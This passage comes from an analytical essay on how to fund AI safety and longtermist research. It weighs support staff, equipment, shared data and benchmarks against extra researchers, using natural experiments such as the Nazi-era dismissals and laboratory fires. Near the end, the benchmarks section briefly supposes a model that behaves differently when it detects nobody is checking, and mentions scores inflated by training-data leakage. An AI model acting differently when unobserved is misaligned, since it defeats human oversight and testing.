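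The best objection in the comments came from someone with a lot of hiring experience, who would choose the former researcher. The commenter argued that a technical person can learn to manage people adequately, but a manager can't easily learn enough of the technical side to set priorities. A mathematician and former civil servant agreed, and had once taught maths to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, all of whom dropped out. The first commenter also doubted that employers demand much proof of commitment, having hired several people who looked less committed than either of Clay's candidates. But two or three of those hires might have been rejected if the person reading their applications hadn't recognised what made them stand out, which supports Clay's point that employers understand a MATS fellowship better than other experience.

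This objection holds for research managers and for leaders who choose between technical projects. It is much weaker for an accountant, an events manager, or the research editor whom the AI governance centre GovAI advertised for in *(Senior) Research Editor*. Even for research managers, the question is open. In the interviews for *AI Safety Is Maturing. Is Its Generalist Talent Pipeline?*, one participant thought that a good project manager without research context would struggle, while another thought they could pick it up in weeks.

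Other commenters explained why organisations don't simply train juniors in operations. A weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time, whereas a mishandled contract or payroll can do real damage. Clay replied that he had heard the same from organisations. Another objection was that leadership has no training route because nobody knows how to teach it well. If so, adding fellowships won't help.

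The imbalance has shrunk a little since Clay wrote. Topaz and colleagues counted roughly seven non-research fellowships in April 2026, with around 300 places a year, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 places in research fellowships. These places are roughly in proportion to existing jobs, since they estimate that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety and a few thousand do research. To support the argument, Clay would need evidence that employers want a different mix of research and non-research staff from the one they have.

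Job advertisements offer some evidence of which roles are missing. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of AI safety vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board. Employers wanted research skills in 43% of them, policy skills in 24%, software engineering in 21%, and operations in 15–19%, depending on the method of counting. An advertisement can list several skills. There were about four operations vacancies for every ten in research, a much higher ratio than in the fellowships. But an organisation can hire its finance or legal staff from ordinary careers, as Topaz and colleagues point out, so the fellowships don't need to match the vacancies one for one.

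### Where supporting staff would come from

Experienced supporting staff are scarce too. MATS wants to fill more than 40 full-time posts in a year, many of them unusual or highly technical, according to its job advertisement *Recruiting Lead*. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, which takes vacancies from organisations' own hiring systems, listed a minimum amount of experience for only 11 of 69 roles, but the median among those was four years. A funder who pays for an engineer or a head of operations may therefore wait as long for a suitable person as one who pays for a researcher.

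The field loses even more when the new manager used to be a researcher. MATS Research's solution to the shortage of supervision relies partly on such people, and participants in the 2026 interviews described researchers who had moved into management out of duty rather than because it suited them. Someone who gives up research to manage eight people has to raise those people's output by more than 12.5% on average to replace what the field lost.

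Hiring from outside the field avoids that loss. Software engineers are the easiest to hire this way, because so many industries train them. For operations roles, success depends largely on how strict employers are. Topaz and colleagues include strong commitment to the mission and meaningful knowledge of AI safety among the core requirements, which rules out most experienced managers. One organisation in the 2026 interviews nevertheless gave a senior role dealing with outside institutions to someone with no AI safety experience, who learned the context in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. A commenter on those interviews doubted that this could happen often without a lot of mentoring. Another, who runs a career bootcamp, was surprised to hear of a shortage, because the bootcamp attracts many accomplished professionals, often generalists, who want to work in AI safety. If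 the bootcamp's applicants are as good as that suggests, better screening might fill more posts than a new training programme.

Training now exists on a small scale. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first group on the programme that Topaz and colleagues announced. The group spent three months in Berkeley in 2026. Some built research tools or worked as chiefs of staff, while others ran workshops for people entering the field or supported university groups. The workshops and university groups add researchers rather than making existing ones more productive.

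None of these surveys and interviews measures how much a supporting hire adds to research. GovAI expects its editor to increase the amount and quality of its output, but this is a hope expressed in a job advertisement. Other sciences employ technicians, staff scientists (career researchers who don't lead their own groups) and research software engineers. Comparing laboratories that have such staff with laboratories that don't would probably overstate what the staff contribute, since a laboratory that can afford technicians can also afford better equipment and attract stronger scientists. Following the same laboratory before and after a hire deals with some of this, but a new grant may have paid for both the technician and everything else that improved. A fairer test would compare groups that won funding for a technician with groups that narrowly missed it.

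### What people leave out when asked

People tend to report the problems they run into in their own jobs. When Anaconda asked what got in the way of putting models into use, data scientists most often named managing software dependencies, while developers and system administrators named security standards. A longtermist researcher asked about wasted time will likewise mention a script that broke that morning, but may not think of a dataset that would let researchers study a new question, because nobody has ever had it.

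Employers' answers also miss some needs. Employers name the posts they are trying to fill, so they leave out roles they have already filled through referrals, and an organisation that has never had a data manager may not know to ask for one. Vacancies are better evidence than opinions because the employer has at least set money aside, but they miss jobs filled through personal contacts. Most of the organisations in the 2026 interviews found their generalists that way.

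A commenter on those interviews suggested adding up what the field spends on each kind of role instead of asking people what they lack. Spending would show what employers have chosen so far, but in a young field those choices may be poor. A funder could test the question more directly by giving research groups a fixed sum, letting each choose whether to spend it on another researcher, an engineer or software, and comparing what the groups produced over the next few years.

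## Natural experiments in losing or gaining scientists and equipment

Nobody seems to have run such a trial. The closest substitutes are natural experiments, in which a war, an accident or a political upheaval changes the number of scientists or the amount of equipment in some places but not in others, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

Ordinary comparisons between departments are a misleading way to measure how much scientists and facilities each contribute, because good departments attract both people and money. Star scientists like to work at productive universities and make them more productive, and these universities then attract more funding for laboratories and buildings, as Waldinger explains in a summary of the research. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, avoided this problem by studying two disasters that hit German and Austrian universities.

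### Dismissals and bombing in Germany and Austria

Waldinger followed physics, chemistry and mathematics departments from 1926 to 1980. Dismissals began in April 1933, when the Nazi government passed a law removing Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, including academics. German universities lost more than 1,000 academics, including about 15% of physicists, 14% of chemists and 19% of mathematicians. Losses ranged from zero to 60% of a department's professors.

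The shock to facilities was Allied bombing. British bombers flew mostly at night and from 1942 increasingly aimed at whole cities. According to a Progress Forum post with the same title as the paper, *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, only about a fifth of the bombers got within five miles of their destination, so which university buildings they hit was largely a matter of luck.

Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. Losing 10% of its facilities to bombing reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much. Departments that had lost scientists were still behind almost 50 years later, whereas the bombed departments had recovered by 1961. By 1970 the bombed departments seem to have been doing better than if they had never been bombed, perhaps because postwar rebuilding modernised them.

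The post also quotes Waldinger's estimates that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output by 9,576 articles in top journals between 1933 and 1980, or about 33.5%, and that bombing reduced output in the departments it hit by 1,028 such articles between 1944 and 1980, or about 5.7%. Waldinger concludes that the dismissals contributed about nine times as much to the decline of German science as bombing did. That ratio depends partly on how much of each input Germany lost and for how long, so the fourfold difference between the effects of equal percentage losses is a better guide to how much each input mattered at the time.

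The dismissed scientists published only 1,181 top-journal articles between 1933 and 1980, about an eighth of what their old departments lost. Much of the rest of the loss seems to have come from worse hiring. In Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*, Waldinger says that the quality of new hires collapsed and did not recover after a department lost its stars. The department may have lost the ability to recognise good candidates, or good candidates may no longer have wanted to come. According to the post, the long-run effect of losing a scientist in the top 5% was between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations.

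Established colleagues who stayed behind published about as much as before, but PhD students suffered. In mathematics departments that lost good professors, for example, students were less likely to publish their dissertations in top journals and had worse job prospects. This fits the shortage of supervisors that AI safety organisations described to MATS Research.

These results are strong evidence for the value of exceptional researchers but weaker evidence for training more specialists, since the average graduate of a training programme won't draw other talented people into a field. The dismissed physicists made up 15% of their profession but had received 64% of the citations to work published before 1933. The results arguably support keeping a field's best people more than they support adding to its numbers.

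The departments' losses also overstate the loss to science as a whole. Many of the dismissed scientists kept working in the United States or Britain, and some of the young researchers who would once have gone to Göttingen presumably went to Princeton instead. A funder who wants more research done, no matter where, should count only the change in the total amount of research.

A commenter on the post suggested that good candidates may have avoided departments that had expelled Jewish scientists, and wondered whether the results would have been the same if those scientists had died of disease. This seems possible, but the dismissals resulted from a national law, and the post reports that they had little to do with the number of ardent Nazis in a department. The law also applied to departments with few Jewish scientists, so revulsion at the policy can explain the difference only if candidates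 held it against the departments that had lost the most people.

The field's small size strengthens the comparison with longtermist research. Germany had fewer than 400 university physicists in 1931, from junior lecturers to full professors, which is below McAleese's count for technical AI safety. In fields this small, a few people can strongly influence where newcomers go.

The war in Ukraine gives some support to Waldinger's ranking. In *War and Science in Ukraine*, Ganguli and Waldinger report that Ukrainian scientists' output of papers fell by about 10% after the Russian invasion. About 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, and 22% of top universities had suffered physical destruction. They think the loss of people explains most of the fall. But the war also affected Ukrainian science in other ways, such as cutting collaboration with Russians by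 more than 40%, so it is a much less clean natural experiment than the German one.

### Equipment that researchers build for themselves

Waldinger warns that his historical findings may not be a good guide to current policy because science now relies far more on expensive equipment. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied more recent losses and seem to have reached the opposite conclusion.

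The researchers searched news archives, official incident reports and the diary of the Animal Liberation Front for events that had damaged laboratories between 1980 and 2012. Most were fires, natural disasters, technical failures or attacks by activists. They excluded events that killed or injured scientists and events that seemed to result from the scientists' own carelessness. To find out what each laboratory had lost, they also emailed a questionnaire to about 16,000 scientists, of whom 1,475 replied. The final sample covered 102 events and 244 affected heads of laboratories. They matched each of these with a scientist at another institution who had a similar field, career stage and publication record, for a total of 488 people.

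After the event, the affected lab heads published 16% fewer papers than their matched controls, or about 0.62 fewer a year. When Baruffaldi and Gaessler weighted papers by journal impact, the fall was 18%. Neither measure showed signs of recovery after 20 years. The fall was about twice as large for the most-cited 5% of papers as for the less-cited half, so counting papers alone understates the damage.

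The lost equipment does seem to have caused the decline in publications. Lab heads in the same departments whose laboratories escaped the damage published no less than their own controls, and the same was true of those with damage below $100,000. The affected scientists published about 18% fewer papers as last author, but about as many as first author. The last author is usually the head of the laboratory that provided the equipment, while the first author usually did most of the work. Stress or a loss of motivation would probably have reduced first-author papers too.

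The kind of equipment mattered most. Generic capital is anything a laboratory can buy from a supplier, including fairly unusual instruments. Specialised capital is what researchers make over time for a particular line of work, such as home-built instruments or genetically engineered mice. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz in 2002 did an estimated $4 million of damage, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

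Lab heads who lost specialised capital produced about 24% less impact-weighted research over the following years. Those who lost only generic capital fell behind for about two years and then largely caught up. Their output was about 6% lower on average, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This comparison is less secure than the overall result. Fewer than 10% of the laboratories lost specialised capital alone, so most of the group that suffered lasting harm had lost generic equipment as well. Scientists who build unique equipment may also differ from others. In a comment, the Progress Forum post's writer suggested that they may be unusually dedicated to one problem, or may doubt that they could contribute as much elsewhere. Baruffaldi and Gaessler accept that the comparison doesn't establish causation by itself, and support their interpretation with statements from the scientists.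 One had worked on the same fruit-fly system for 35 years, since graduate school, and permanently lost part of it.

They explain the pattern with a simple model. A scientist spends a share i of working time building specialised capital K with the help of generic equipment G, so K grows at a rate of i·G. The remaining time produces research:

R = (1 − i)·A·K^β

Here A is how productive the topic is, and β is how much specialised capital matters. In the model, it is best to build first and do research afterwards. A scientist who loses K has to build again, with generic equipment that has aged and fewer working years left to use the result. Their output therefore stays lower than it would have been, unless they find a better topic.

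The model also explains why people stay on old topics. Switching is worthwhile only if the new topic is more than (1 + θK/G)^(β + 1) times as productive as the old one, where θ is the rate at which equipment and topics go out of date. With invented values of 0.5 for both θK/G and β, a new topic has to be 1.84 times as productive to justify abandoning the existing equipment. Once the equipment has gone, any improvement in productivity justifies switching.

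The data fit this reasonably well. Among lab heads who lost specialised capital, those in older laboratories moved furthest into new topics and lost about 16% of their output, compared with 33% in newer laboratories. One scientist described the disaster as a chance to work on what was interesting now instead of two years ago. So a specialised tool can have a hidden drawback: it encourages researchers to stay on a topic after a better one has appeared. The multiplier formula leaves out this effect, which could be large in AI safety, where new models can quickly make a research question less important.

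Baruffaldi and Gaessler offer two reasons why their results differ from Waldinger's. First, the scientists they studied recovered from losing generic capital, just as the departments Waldinger studied recovered from losing buildings. Second, Waldinger followed departments, while they followed individuals. A department can renovate or hire somebody new, so it may recover even if a scientist who lost their life's work in a fire never does. Baruffaldi and Gaessler did not study the loss of people, so their results can't show whether people or equipment matter more.

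The distinction also makes the choice between tools and people less clear-cut, because specialised capital consists largely of researchers' own time. Baruffaldi and Gaessler doubt that more research funding would directly produce much of it. They suggest modern laboratories, longer grants, and incentives for scientists to share what they build, since sharing means giving up a private advantage. A longtermist funder might likewise do better to give a good research team an engineer and several years of secure funding than to commission a specialised tool from outside.

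### What happens when specialists arrive

The evidence so far concerns losses of scientists and equipment, whereas a training programme adds people. Borjas and Doran studied a sudden addition in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse, and many settled in the United States. They were accomplished researchers who needed no further training, so their arrival should have helped American mathematics more than an equal number of new graduates would have.

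Decades of isolation had left the two countries with different strengths. American mathematicians published about three times as many papers overall as Soviet mathematicians, but for every American paper, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics. The newcomers therefore competed with some Americans and hardly at all with others. Few people had expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so the Americans had not chosen their specialities with this competition in mind.

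Borjas and Doran used records of every mathematics paper published over 70 years to compare American mathematicians by how much their work overlapped with Soviet mathematics. Those with the most overlap became less productive after 1992. They were less likely to write an exceptionally successful paper, and the weaker ones were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. Papers by Soviet émigrés roughly made up for the Americans' lost output, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output had grown much.

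Students supervised by Soviet émigrés had more productive careers than other students at the same institutions. But students whose American supervisors worked on Soviet-style topics did worse, and their losses outweighed the first group's gains.

The likely explanation is that American universities had a limited number of posts and journals had limited space. Mathematicians in countries that received few émigrés could still face more competition for journal pages, and Borjas and Doran's international comparisons suggest that competition for posts and for pages both mattered. American scientists told the *New York Times* in 1990 that they had benefited immensely from Soviet visitors. They may well have gained valuable ideas, but those benefits didn't show up as higher output.

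The results in chemistry seem to have been better. According to Clarivate, a 2014 study by Moser, Waldinger and colleagues found that US patents rose by 31% in the fields of chemists who had fled Germany. The émigrés appear to have attracted new people to those fields, the reverse of what happened to the departments they left. The study measured patents rather than papers, and patents are not limited by journal space. Chemists could also work in industry, so an émigré's arrival did not necessarily displace an American.

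These results support Drayton's worry about the shortage of positions. Technical AI safety has been growing quickly, so it looks more like an expanding industry than like American mathematics in the 1990s. But at organisations with headcount limits or too few supervisors, newly trained researchers may still mostly displace other candidates.

The newcomers also displaced Americans most where both did the same kind of mathematics. Similarly, a tenth researcher on a popular topic in interpretability may add little, while somebody who brings an unfamiliar method could add a lot. Training programmes that teach everyone the techniques currently popular in the field would miss much of this benefit.

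Equipment had also influenced what the Soviet newcomers knew. Borjas and Doran note that the Soviet Union spent relatively little on fields that needed experiments or equipment, and lagged well behind the United States in computer science. A lack of tools can therefore change which questions researchers learn to ask, as well as slow their existing work.

### From percentages to prices

None of these studies compares a dollar spent on equipment with a dollar spent on researchers. Waldinger's short-run results imply that facilities were the better buy if a tenth of them cost less than a quarter as much as a tenth of the scientists. That could easily have been true in the 1940s. The Progress Forum post reports that two severely bombed institutes at the University of Cologne claimed damages of about $300,000 for chemistry and a little over $800,000 for applied physics, in 2011 dollars. At the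 salary in the worked example, $300,000 would pay two researchers for a year, although German scientists of the time no doubt earned much less in real terms.

The loss of scientists had a lasting effect and the loss of buildings did not, but this doesn't prove that researchers are a better investment than equipment. The bombed departments recovered because somebody paid to rebuild them. Their recovery shows that money can replace a building, but it doesn't show that the building contributed little. The lasting effect of the dismissals shows how hard it was to replace the scientists. If an input is that hard to replace, a funder will also struggle to buy more of it.

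A rough calculation with Baruffaldi and Gaessler's figures suggests that equipment is better value than extra researchers. Laboratories with damage of between $100,000 and $1 million, the most common range, lost about 20% of their impact-weighted output. The average laboratory had about nine people, so if each contributed equally, this was like losing nearly two of them. Two researchers at $150,000 each would cost $300,000 every year, while most equipment is a one-off purchase. However, the damage figures leave out the years scientists spent developing specialised capital, such as a set of strains that took 14 years to breed but might have a market price close to zero.

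Evidence on adding equipment is scarcer. The closest case in Baruffaldi and Gaessler's study is lab heads who lost only off-the-shelf equipment, which insurers or employers often replaced with new models. Those in the oldest third of laboratories later produced over 60% more impact-weighted research than expected from their controls. This is one small subgroup, so the exact figure is unreliable. But together with the modernised German departments, it suggests that replacing obsolete equipment can substantially increase research output, even though losing ordinary equipment does little lasting harm.

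Buildings are a poor proxy for the tools Drayton had in mind. Unlike most mathematicians, chemists need laboratories, yet bombing had much the same estimated effect on both. Perhaps splitting the data by subject left too few departments to detect a difference. Bombing may also have done much of its harm by disrupting people's work in general, in which case the 0.05 figure is weak evidence about the effect of any kind of research equipment.

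Software and data also differ from physical equipment because copying them costs almost nothing. A dataset with copies elsewhere can survive a fire, and one team can use it without leaving less for others. But the specialised capital that Baruffaldi and Gaessler studied belonged to one laboratory and was hard for anyone else to use. The nearest equivalent in longtermist research is probably code that an AI safety team writes for its own experiments and never documents. A backup would protect the files, but the team could still lose most of the code's value if the person who wrote it left.

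## Natural experiments with shared data, materials and research tools

A laboratory can share its materials by giving them to an organisation that maintains them and sends samples to anyone who asks. Biologists have been doing this for about a century. Some collections were transferred for reasons that had little to do with their scientific value, which lets economists estimate the effect of sharing.

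### Biological resource centres

A biological resource centre collects living research materials, such as cell lines, microorganisms and DNA, and distributes them to researchers. The largest is the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia, which dates from 1925, holds more than a million materials and sends out over 250,000 a year.

*Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2011) compares these centres with the usual alternative, requesting a sample from the scientist who developed the material. That scientist may not want to help a rival, whereas a centre supplies everyone on the same terms. A centre also tests its materials to certify that they are genuine. By the 1970s HeLa, an unusually vigorous line of cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of widely used cell lines, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. Testing takes specialised equipment and skilled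 staff, but a centre can spread those fixed costs over many users. Centres also preserve materials that nobody needs yet. A microorganism from a hot spring in Yellowstone had no known practical use when it arrived at ATCC. More than 15 years after its discovery, Kary Mullis used it to develop the polymerase chain reaction, now a standard way to copy DNA.

The best materials are more likely to end up in a centre, so a simple comparison would exaggerate what the centre contributes. Furman and Stern avoided this problem by studying three collections that moved to ATCC for reasons unrelated to the quality of the materials. Funding pressures at the Salk Institute and at Sloan-Kettering, a cancer centre, led to two of the transfers in the early 1980s. The third began in 1994, when Adi Gazdar left the National Cancer Institute for a university in Texas. Other researchers could get the materials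 before the transfers, so the study measures the benefit of a better-run source rather than the benefit of having any access at all.

Each material had a published paper describing it, which later users would normally cite. Furman and Stern tracked 108 of these papers and matched each with another from the same journal and year, usually on a closely related subject. Citations rose by 57–135% after the transfer, depending on the statistical model. The increase was about 40% in the first years and more than 125% after ten years. One model suggests that the papers received 112% more citations than their matches even apart from this increase, so simply comparing the two groups would have greatly overstated the effect of the transfer.

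New users account for part of the rise. After the transfers, the number of institutions citing a paper for the first time in a given year rose by 98%. Citations from papers that spanned several subjects rose by more than 150%, while citations from single-subject papers fell slightly. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports a gain of 116% for papers from lesser-known journals and 70% for those from leading ones. Perhaps a certificate from ATCC matters more when readers have less reason to trust the original result.

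The biggest doubt is about the timing of the largest transfer. In a 2002 draft, Furman and Stern found that citations to the Salk Institute's collection had risen in each of the four years before its transfer, so they dropped that collection from their remaining estimates. Without it, the estimated increase in citations after transfer was still above 40%. The same collection supplies 72 of the 108 papers in the published study, which finds no clear upward trend before the transfers and gets similar results whichever collection it excludes. The effect is probably real, but the lower end of the published range seems a safer guide to its size than the upper end.

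Another worry is that researchers may have just switched from one material to another. Furman and Stern tested this by checking whether citations fell for related papers by the same scientists, and found that they rose. However, this test can't detect researchers who switched from a different laboratory's materials. More citations also show that more people used the work, but are weak evidence that it led to better research than those people would have done anyway.

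### What an extra citation costs

In *Biological Resource Centers*, Stern (2004) argues that science policy should start from a clear understanding of how these centres spread knowledge. In their talk *A Penny for your Quotes?*, Furman and Stern (2007) asked whether the next dollar of public money should fund a new experiment or make the materials from an old one available. Since most research money pays for people, this is probably the closest anyone has come to comparing the value of spending on shared infrastructure with that of spending on more researchers.

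In the published study, Furman and Stern repeat the comparison with updated figures. An earlier study of American biology departments had estimated that a citation from ordinary research cost $2,400 at the ten best departments, or $2,887 in 2002 dollars. Depositing a material costs about $10,000, the top of the range in an international survey of centres. Furman and Stern assume that a deposit raises citations over five years by 67.7%, one of their more cautious estimates, and divide $10,000 by the number of extra citations to get the cost of each.

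| Source of the deposited material | Citations in five years without deposit | Extra citations | Cost of each | Times cheaper than ordinary research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology department outside the top ten | 14.3 | 9.7 | $1,031 | 2.8 |
| Top-ten biology department | 24.6 | 16.7 | $599 | 4.8 |
| The three transferred collections | 60 | 41.0 | $244 | 11.8 |

Earlier versions gave an advantage of roughly three to five times in 2002 and 2.8 to 10.6 times in 2007. The ratios in the 2007 talk don't match the costs listed beside them, which give a range of 1.9 to 8.9 times. MIT News reports a tenfold saving, which applies only to materials as popular as those in the transferred collections.

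Some of the assumptions favour the centres. The 67.7% comes from cell lines that somebody had already thought worth collecting, and a randomly chosen material might attract no orders. The calculation also applies the full increase to a paper's first five years, although the effect took time to build up. If the increase is 40%, the advantage for an ordinary department falls from 2.8 times to about 1.7 times. But the calculation also leaves out citations after the first five years, when the effect was largest.

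The comparison also treats a citation to old work as equal to a citation to new work. A deposit increases the use of a discovery that someone else has already funded, and the scientists who then cite it have to fund their own experiments. If funders paid only for deposits, there would soon be nothing left to deposit. The calculation therefore supports moving some money from research to sharing, as Furman and Stern recommend, but it can't show how much to move.

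The result depends heavily on the number of users. On these figures, a deposit beats ordinary research only if the paper would otherwise have received more than about five citations in five years. The 2002 draft included a fourth collection, of protists (single-celled organisms such as amoebae), whose papers received about one citation a year. Even if a deposit helped these papers as much as it helped the cancer papers, it would only about match ordinary research. The draft found no benefit, but with ten papers and only a few years of data, it could easily have missed one.

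The $10,000 pays for adding one item to a centre that already has freezers, staff and a reputation. A small field without a centre would have to build one first, a cost that the table leaves out.

### Opening up existing data and materials

The US government made a similar change to satellite images. The Landsat programme has photographed the Earth's surface since 1972, but in 1985 the government handed it to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and banned users from sharing them. In 1995 the government took it back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study of change in three places needed at least six images, so its data bill fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or less if a colleague already had some of them.

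In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) used about 24,000 papers to measure the effect. Clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the world with far fewer good images than others, so cheaper access should have helped research on the well-photographed areas most. They divided the land into blocks about 115 miles across and compared blocks that had many good images before 1985 with blocks that had few.

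The number of papers per block each year tripled relative to the poorly photographed blocks, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold. These increases were from a very low base, since the average block had 0.15 papers a year. The chance that a block had any paper in a given year rose by about half. Interest in environmental science was growing over the same period, but Landsat papers increased faster than other papers in the earth and environmental sciences.

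Nagaraj and colleagues also found that cheaper access helped scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions the most. New users tended to study neglected regions close to home and to introduce new topics. A 43% discount seems unlikely to have tripled output on its own, so the right to share images may have mattered more, although the study can't separate the two effects. When the images became free in 2008, their use grew exponentially, according to *Current and near-term advances in Earth observation for ecological applications*.

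Patents restricted access to some genetically engineered mice until the late 1990s. Academics who wanted to use mice made with either of two techniques, Cre-lox and Onco, needed a costly licence from the chemical company DuPont and had to report to it every year. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee. Access to mice made with a third, more common technique, knock-out, did not change.

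*Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2016) compared later citations to the papers that introduced each type of mouse, using data on 2,171 mice (American Economic Association, *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?*, 2016). After the agreements, most of the additional citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers came from researchers and institutions that had not cited them before. Papers about older mice normally attract fewer new keywords each year as the obvious topics run out, but for these mice the number rose again. According to Aghion's Collège de France lecture slides, both basic and applied research increased.

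Aghion and colleagues found no decline in the engineering of new mice after access became cheaper, even though scientists stood to earn less from them. Many of the inventors were academics who presumably cared more about recognition than royalties, so this result may not hold for a company whose main business is selling data.

NASA had already launched the satellites and scientists had already bred the mice, so both studies measure the benefit of letting more people use them and leave out the cost of creating them. The studies are good evidence for persuading a company or government to release data it already has. They are much weaker evidence for building a new dataset, because a funder must pay the full cost before knowing whether anybody will want it.

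### Cheaper tools and who can use them

Research tools can also become cheaper by accident. In 2010 Microsoft released Kinect, a motion sensor for its games console, and hobbyists quickly worked out how to connect it to ordinary computers. Researchers could then track human movement without the costly equipment and specialised programming usually needed before. *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) found that after Kinect appeared, researchers produced more ideas and moved further from their previous topics. Both effects were stronger among researchers who had not worked on motion sensing before.

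Teodoridis also studied the make-up of research teams and found that cheap sensors reduced the need to work with motion-sensing specialists. So a tool can substitute for one kind of expert while making others more productive. In longtermist research, a good software library might let a biosecurity researcher run a model without hiring a programmer. The researcher would still need to know which pandemic questions are worth modelling. Drayton's argument applies mainly to people with that knowledge.

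In the 1980s, Bitnet carried email and files between universities. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008) used papers from seven leading engineering journals and found that engineers at two universities wrote more papers together once both universities had joined the network. Middle-ranked universities benefited most, largely by collaborating more with top-ranked ones. The study is better evidence about collaboration than about total output, and it offers little evidence on whether engineers changed topics. Still, it suggests that easier communication can bring in capable people who lack a post at an elite institution, which was one of Drayton's hopes for tools.

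### When a shared supplier fails

When researchers share infrastructure, one accident can affect a whole field. By 1989 the Jackson Laboratory in Maine was breeding more than two million research mice a year for over 11,000 scientists. That May a fire killed about 400,000 mice and cut the laboratory's breeding capacity by at least half. The laboratory kept the founding animals for its inbred strains elsewhere, so no strain died out, but production did not recover until mid-1991.

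*Fire & Mice* (Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler, 2020) compares 43 mouse strains that ran short with 44 that did not. Researchers published fewer papers on the affected strains, and use of those strains did not recover even after the laboratory returned to full capacity. The paper also uses old order lists to identify about 100 scientists whose mice never arrived on time, and matches them with scientists outside the United States. The affected scientists published less, especially if they had no substitute, and moved into topics new to them. These results are preliminary, and the paper gives no figures for the size of the losses.

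These results concern papers on particular strains, which may explain their apparent conflict with the laboratory accidents in the previous section, where scientists who lost only off-the-shelf equipment caught up after about two years. Scientists who switched to another strain during the shortage may have had no reason to switch back, and their later work would count towards the comparison group. The loss of research was therefore probably smaller for biology as a whole than for the affected strains.

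Users who find an alternative during an interruption may never return, so a year's gap between grants could permanently reduce a tool's use even if it still works well. The Jackson Laboratory survived partly because the NIH helped pay to rebuild it, and few longtermist projects could count on similar help.

### Standards and benchmarks

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), Drayton's example of a standard, shares instructions as well as data. A climate model simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, and research groups build their models differently. If one group predicts more warming than another, the reason could be its model or its assumptions about future emissions.

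CMIP removes most of this ambiguity. Every participating group runs a small core set of experiments, such as simulating the climate since 1850 or suddenly quadrupling the carbon dioxide in the air. The project supplies common input data on greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and the Sun. Groups put their results in a shared archive, using the same variable names and file format. Because the inputs match, differences between the results come mostly from the models and from natural variation in the simulated weather. Scientists who have never run a climate model can download the results to study floods or harvests.

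Participating in CMIP is expensive, and the groups mostly pay for it themselves. They need supercomputer time for long simulations and staff to convert and check the output, and both could otherwise go towards improving their own models. CMIP helps smaller groups take part by keeping the core set of experiments small and making most others optional. Groups also have a strong incentive to join, because reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rely heavily on CMIP results, and a group that stays out has less influence on the reports.

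No natural experiment shows how much climate research CMIP has added. Nearly every major modelling group joined, so there is no comparison group. The multiplier formula doesn't help either, since a standard may not save anyone time.

Benchmark datasets do a similar job in machine learning while requiring much less from participants. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, so two groups can tell whose method works better without exchanging code. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, is the best-known example. A neural network won its annual competition by a wide margin in 2012, which persuaded many researchers to take up the approach. Because everyone could check the result, it probably persuaded more researchers than a theoretical argument would have.

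The usual objection to benchmarks is that researchers start trying to raise the score instead of improving the ability it was meant to measure. They may tune their methods to quirks of the test, and a model may have seen the answers in its training data. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested for such tuning by collecting new photographs with a procedure as close as possible to the original one. Models' accuracy was 11–14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. However, the models that did best on the old test also tended to do best on the new one, which suggests that years of competition had produced real progress, even though the scores overstated it.

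Benchmarks can also affect which questions researchers ask. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch et al., 2021) found that machine learning researchers were concentrating on fewer datasets, many from a few elite institutions. Showing improvement takes longer on a topic without a popular benchmark, because researchers must first argue that the problem matters and then invent a way to measure it.

This is a bigger danger for safety research than for image recognition. Counting how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests is easy, but it's much harder to test whether a model would behave well if it detected that nobody was checking. A benchmark for refusals could draw effort away from the harder problem. Funders could reduce the risk by paying for several competing measures and retiring each one when it stops being informative, although this would sacrifice some of the comparability that makes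 benchmarks useful.

### Which longtermist fields could benefit

The successful cases each had thousands of potential users who studied the same kind of thing, such as a cell line, a strain of mouse or the Earth's surface. Most also had decades of support from a public funder or a large institution.

These natural experiments are also a biased sample. Economists need many papers and citations to measure an effect, so they study widely used infrastructure and leave out databases that nobody opened. The protist collection is a rare exception, and it appeared only in the draft of Furman and Stern's study. The increases from successful projects are therefore a poor guide to what a new project would achieve.

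Long-term funding is hard to secure even in biology. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering collections moved to ATCC because money was short. More recently, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cited several closures as evidence that biological collections aren't attracting the funding they need. *The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA* warns that if such collections close, researchers are more likely to end up with contaminated or wrongly identified materials.

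Interpretability and evaluations are the closest match in longtermist research. McAleese counted only about 100 people in each, but they can study the same publicly available AI models, and many machine learning researchers outside the safety organisations could use the same tools. However, AI models change far faster than mice or coastlines. Citations to the transferred cell lines were still rising ten years later, and a tool built around one generation of models seems very unlikely to last that long. General standards for recording and reporting experiments should stay useful for longer.

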